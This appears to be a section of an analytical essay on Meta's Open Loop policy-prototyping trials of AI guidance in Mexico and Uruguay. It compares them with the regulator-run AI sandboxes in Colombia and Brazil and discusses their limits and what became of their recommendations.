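In 2021 the Eon Resilience Lab, which Del Pozo directed at C Minds, began testing draft AI guidance with companies in Mexico, and in 2022 it started a similar trial in Uruguay. Both trials were part of Open Loop, Meta's programme for testing policy ideas with companies and public bodies. The Mexican companies tested guidance on transparency and explainability. The Uruguayan organisations tested a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less about individuals. Open Loop's summaries of the trials credit organisations but name no individuals, so it is unclear how much of the drafting and analysis Del Pozo did herself.

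### Why test a rule before passing it

Del Pozo mentioned the Mexican trial in her April 2022 interview with Gozain, where she also argued for legal frameworks. She said that even a firm that uses AI only to improve its own processes can cause unexpected problems and lose its users' trust.

Her comments on the EU AI Act in the same interview support trials. If regulators can't predict which uses will go wrong, they can learn something by testing a draft rule on systems companies already run. Judging black-box systems case by case, as she proposed, also requires facts, such as how much accuracy a hospital would lose by switching to a model its doctors can understand.

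The Act as adopted has no general ban on opaque models, so it is closer to Del Pozo's position than she suggested. In *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa*, a study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, Camacho Gutiérrez (2025) lists the Act's risk classes as unacceptable, high and low, and explains that a system's class depends on its intended purpose as well as its function. The idea of a black-box ban may come from the Act's separate requirement that high-risk systems be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results. An opaque model makes this requirement harder to meet, but its developer can still comply. The main difference is that the Act fixes its categories in advance, while Del Pozo wanted to judge each ban separately.

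Testing rules first leaves people unprotected while the trial runs. It also fits awkwardly with her main complaint, that companies neglect safeguards unless something makes them care. Companies that volunteer and face no penalty can show whether a rule is workable, but not how a reluctant company would behave under it.

### Sandboxes and policy prototypes

Del Pozo's biography calls both projects regulatory sandboxes, while Open Loop calls them policy prototyping. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product or service for a limited time under the supervision of a regulator, who sometimes relaxes certain rules. In policy prototyping, companies test a draft law or guide by applying it to their own systems before any authority adopts it. For example, a lender in a sandbox might offer real loans through a new scoring model without the usual licence. In a prototyping trial, the same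 lender might write the explanation that a draft rule would require for a refused loan, and report how long it took.

Open Loop's term is more accurate. The Uruguayan trial ended with a recommendation that policymakers explore its subjects further in sandboxes, which implies that the trial wasn't one itself. Camacho Gutiérrez leaves Uruguay out of a list of Latin American sandboxes and records Mexico's as not yet deployed in May 2024, almost three years after the Mexican trial ended. Still, many people use "sandbox" loosely. France's data protection authority calls its own scheme a sandbox but not a "regulatory" one, because French law doesn't let it suspend any rules.

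The difference between a sandbox and a prototyping trial matters most to customers. Sandboxes often involve real users, and legal scholars whom Camacho Gutiérrez cites found that organisers do not usually obtain users' informed consent. A prototyping trial doesn't expose anyone to weaker rules, but it produces less evidence of what a rule would do for the people it is meant to protect.

Open Loop's *How we work* describes the procedure. The organisers start by identifying the regulator's goal and any requirements that look unclear, costly or technically impossible. They then recruit partners, ideally from government, academia, civil society and industry. Together the partners write the prototype, a playbook that explains with examples how to comply, and a framework for judging whether the prototype achieves its goals. The companies apply all this to their own products, and the test covers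 five things:

- whether participants understand the prototype
- whether it achieves its stated goals
- what it costs to comply with and to enforce
- how it affects different groups
- whether it has unintended consequences

Afterwards the organisers publish a report with recommendations. *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)* describes Open Loop's first trial, which followed this pattern. In 2020, ten European AI businesses spent four weeks applying a draft law on risk assessments.

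Companies can judge well whether a rule is clear and what it costs them to follow. They know much less about how it affects other people, which is presumably why Open Loop wants civil society groups among its partners. But its partner lists for Mexico and Uruguay include no consumer or rights organisation. The closest is C Minds, which was helping to run the trials.

### Transparency and explainability in Mexico

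Transparency differs from explainability. A bank is being transparent if it tells a loan applicant that software scored her request. If it adds that it refused the loan mainly because of her existing debt, it is also explaining the decision, and she knows what to correct or dispute.

From February to August 2021, ten Mexican companies that use AI tested a draft policy on both duties, with an accompanying playbook. The trial was run by Meta, C Minds and the Inter-American Development Bank (through fAIr LAC, its responsible AI initiative), with support from Mexico's data protection authority, INAI. The draft covered AI systems in general, including those that make decisions automatically.

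According to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability*, its summary of the trial, the resulting recommendations were that companies should:

- help users and others understand how a system works
- keep explanations short and easy to follow, while covering the reasons for a decision and the handling of data
- build the information into the product through notifications, messages and visual aids
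- make sure that the benefits of transparency and explainability outweigh the cost and effort

The advice on product design is the most practical. Few people read a privacy policy, but an applicant will probably read a sentence on the screen where she learns she was refused a loan. The advice on short explanations is harder to follow, since a full account of a decision and the data behind it is rarely short. A company could show the main reason first and offer the rest to anyone who asks.

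The cost test is the weakest recommendation. The company pays for an explanation while most of the benefit goes to the customer, so a company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will explain too little. A regulator would have to count the customer's costs and benefits too, including the value of catching a wrong decision. Open Loop's summary gives no figures for the company or the customer.

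Open Loop had earlier run a trial on the same subject in Singapore. Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping* reports that two public authorities there joined Meta in testing a prototype that drew on the government's existing AI governance framework. The authorities therefore had a document of their own to revise afterwards. INAI supported the Mexican trial, but the companies tested a new draft.

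### Privacy-enhancing technologies in Uruguay

In Uruguay, ten organisations tested a playbook between September 2022 and April 2023. It was designed to help them work out which PETs would meet the expectations of data protection law. PETs range from removing or blurring details in a dataset to adding small random errors to published statistics. Meta and the lab led the trial with Uruguay's digital government agency (Agesic), its data protection authority (URCDP) and the Inter-American Development Bank. The organisers used desk research, interviews, surveys and workshops.

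An example with invented numbers shows the problem these techniques address. A clinic in a town of 20,000 people deletes the names from its patient records but keeps each person's sex and date of birth. If residents' ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date, or nearly three for every resident. About seven in ten residents then have a combination that nobody else in town shares, so anyone with a list of residents and their birth dates can put names to most of the records. If the clinic keeps only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations, each shared by about 125 people, and a match no longer identifies one person. The data are also less precise, which could matter to a researcher studying newborns.

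The main recommendation in Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* is to judge this risk case by case, by asking whether the people who might realistically get hold of the data could identify anyone. The clinic could then share full birth dates with a university team that has no list of residents and works under a strict contract, but could not publish them online. This is sensible, because requiring zero risk would block most medical research. But the Uruguayan government's guidance on anonymisation warns that absolute anonymity is hard to guarantee, especially over time, as technology improves and more information becomes available. A dataset that was safe to share in 2023 may not be safe now, and nobody can recall the copies. The approach would therefore need a date for repeating the assessment and someone required to do it.

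Open Loop also wanted policymakers to clarify that organisations may process personal data in order to make it less identifiable. Without that clarification, a clinic could need each patient's permission to protect that patient's privacy. Open Loop also proposed more dialogue between sectors, so that organisations learn to use PETs and agree on what the term means, and public funding for open-source tools that small organisations could use without specialist staff. The funding could help small firms most, since they rarely employ anyone who can build such tools.

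Nine organisations took part in a twin trial in Brazil over the same months, with a different local partner. The Brazilian data protection authority, ANPD, attended as an observer, according to Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* page for Brazil.

### How much ten volunteers can show

A trial with ten companies is a cheap way to find common problems with the wording of a rule. If a third of all companies would misread a clause, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen companies misreads it is about 98%. Such a trial is much worse at finding rare problems. If a problem affects one company in twenty, a trial of ten would miss it about 60% of the time. A trial this small also cannot give a reliable estimate of what a rule would cost a whole economy.

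Those figures also assume that the companies were chosen at random, but these participants volunteered. A company that spends months testing transparency guidance probably cares about the subject more than most. By Del Pozo's account, the typical company sees ethics as an expense, and the companies that secretly sell patients' data are the least likely to sign up. The volunteers' criticism is still useful, because if willing companies cannot follow a rule, others will do no better. But their success with a rule doesn't show that it would work for other companies.

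Open Loop's published procedure doesn't include a comparison group. The organisers can find out whether a sentence is confusing by asking participants, but they need a comparison group to show that a playbook made explanations better, because companies might have improved over the same months anyway. A small comparison would be to give customers explanations written with and without the playbook and check which ones they understood.

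The Mexican report came out in August 2023, two years after testing ended, and the Uruguayan report in 2024, at least eight months after testing ended there. After the Mexican tests, ChatGPT brought generative AI into general use and changed which systems most needed explaining. Advice about clear notices stays relevant for a long time, so the delay hurt the findings' chances of influencing anyone more than it made them outdated.

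The most serious concern is that Meta runs the programme and has an interest in rules that would cover its own products. In the Asian trial, it was also one of the twelve participants thanked in Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability* (2022). Meta has used results from the programme in its lobbying. Its *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023) reports that participants found a requirement for "complete" and "error-free" datasets unrealistic and warned against overly detailed rules on reporting.

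The participants had a point about datasets. No large dataset is free of errors, the European Parliament had already suggested a "best effort" standard, and the final Act asks for error-free data only as far as possible. Companies also know things about their own systems that a regulator cannot easily learn otherwise, and Meta paid attention to a region that large technology companies often overlook when they discuss regulation. The greater risk is in the choice of questions. A programme designed to find unclear or costly requirements will find them, and will tend to recommend flexibility. It is less likely to discover that a rule is too weak, because the people who would notice are mostly customers. For example, the Uruguayan proposal on anonymisation is reasonable, but it would also suit any company that holds a lot of personal data, since data protection law generally stops applying once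 data counts as anonymous. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the questions itself and having someone independent analyse the answers.

### Sandboxes run by regulators in Colombia and Brazil

In Colombia, a public body led the AI sandbox from the start. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, the country's data protection authority, published a draft plan in November 2020 and received 77 comments. The final terms, in its *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in Artificial Intelligence projects* (2021), limited entry to e-commerce, advertising and marketing projects that were still at the design stage and had not begun to process personal data. Participants got free, non-binding advice but no exemption from data protection law, so in practice the sandbox was more a legal advice service than an experiment.

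Colombia's program attracted few participants. According to Camacho Gutiérrez, the authority admitted two projects in 2021, a digital microcredit model and a chatbot for the city of Barranquilla, then one in 2022 and apparently none in 2023. It had not published any results or lessons by the time of her research, which ran to the end of 2023 with some updates to May 2024. Official papers in Brazil and Chile nevertheless cited Colombia as a success. Open Loop's trials had more participants and produced public reports, although these came late.

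Brazil's sandbox is more ambitious. ANPD wants to know what companies must do to meet the transparency duties that the country's data protection law attaches to automated decisions. This is close to the question in the Mexican trial. ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/2025* (2025) ranks six approved applicants. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the agency initially selected the top three. By March 2026, the fourth-placed company, Prevvine, which makes a medical language model, had replaced the third. Of the other two, Synapse works on passenger flow in railways and Metatext works on security for AI systems.

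The agency plans six rounds of testing, and researchers at the University of São Paulo do the technical work. For Prevvine, five health professionals from different parts of Brazil are to write 30 prompts each and assess the answers. That would give 150 answers assessed by people who don't work for the company, which surveys and workshops with companies cannot provide. ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* covers only the first round, which began on 18 March 2026 and consisted of preparation. In that round, connecting Prevvine's system to the university's testing software took three rounds of adjustments, and the scope for Metatext was reduced.

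Brazil's sandbox has three companies, an even smaller sample than Open Loop had. But the agency running it can use the results in its own AI rules, while Open Loop can only make recommendations. The tests are meant to supply evidence for the official impact analysis of those rules (ANPD, 2025).

Camacho Gutiérrez is sceptical of the whole approach. She compared four European cases with seven in Latin America and found that human rights received little attention in most of them and that any results were mainly guides and reports. She asks why a sandbox that only offers advice needs a special legal structure, when regulators can already give advice without one. This objection mostly doesn't apply to policy prototyping, which needs no such structure. But her other main demand, a role for citizens, fully applies. The Mexican organisers could, for example, have asked ten customers who had been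 refused loans whether the explanations were useful.

### What the authorities did with the results

Open Loop lists INAI as a supporter of the Mexican trial but does not report that INAI decided to adopt the guidance. INAI had little time to do so, because a constitutional reform of 20 December 2024 abolished it sixteen months after the report came out, according to the Supreme Court (SCJN) document *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 114/2024 y su acumulada 120/2024* (2026). New laws on transparency and data protection took effect in March 2025, including one on personal data held by private companies. A federal ministry, the Secretariat for Anti-Corruption and Good Governance, took over INAI's functions, according to IDC Online's *Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno asumirá funciones del INAI* (2025).

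INAI had been autonomous under the constitution, while the secretariat belongs to the executive. Guzmán García (2025), in *Retos en la garantía de derechos humanos*, treats the loss of institutional independence as a central issue for data protection. The danger is greatest when the government's own systems are at fault, because one part of the executive then has to investigate another. Oversight of access to public information has also become more scattered. Fundar, a Mexican civil society group, counts more than 270 responsible authorities in *Nuevo modelo de transparencia* (2026), where there used to be INAI and 32 local bodies. It does welcome some changes, such as a longer list of information that public bodies must publish without a request. INAI, which had backed the trial and whose staff knew it best, no longer exists, but the secretariat could still take up the trial's recommendations,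 and so could Congress in the AI bill before it.

In Uruguay both public partners still exist. Agesic has issued its own recommendations on transparency and explainability, the subject of the Mexican trial, but it presents them as an adaptation of international frameworks and its national AI strategy. Uruguay also has a legal basis for the sandboxes that Open Loop recommended. *Agenda Digital Uruguay 2025*, Maneiro's presentation for Agesic, cites article 75 of Law 20.212, which deals with controlled test environments. That law dates from November 2023, after the trial ended but before Open Loop published its report. The report therefore can't have prompted the law, though Agesic's staff may have picked up ideas during the trial.
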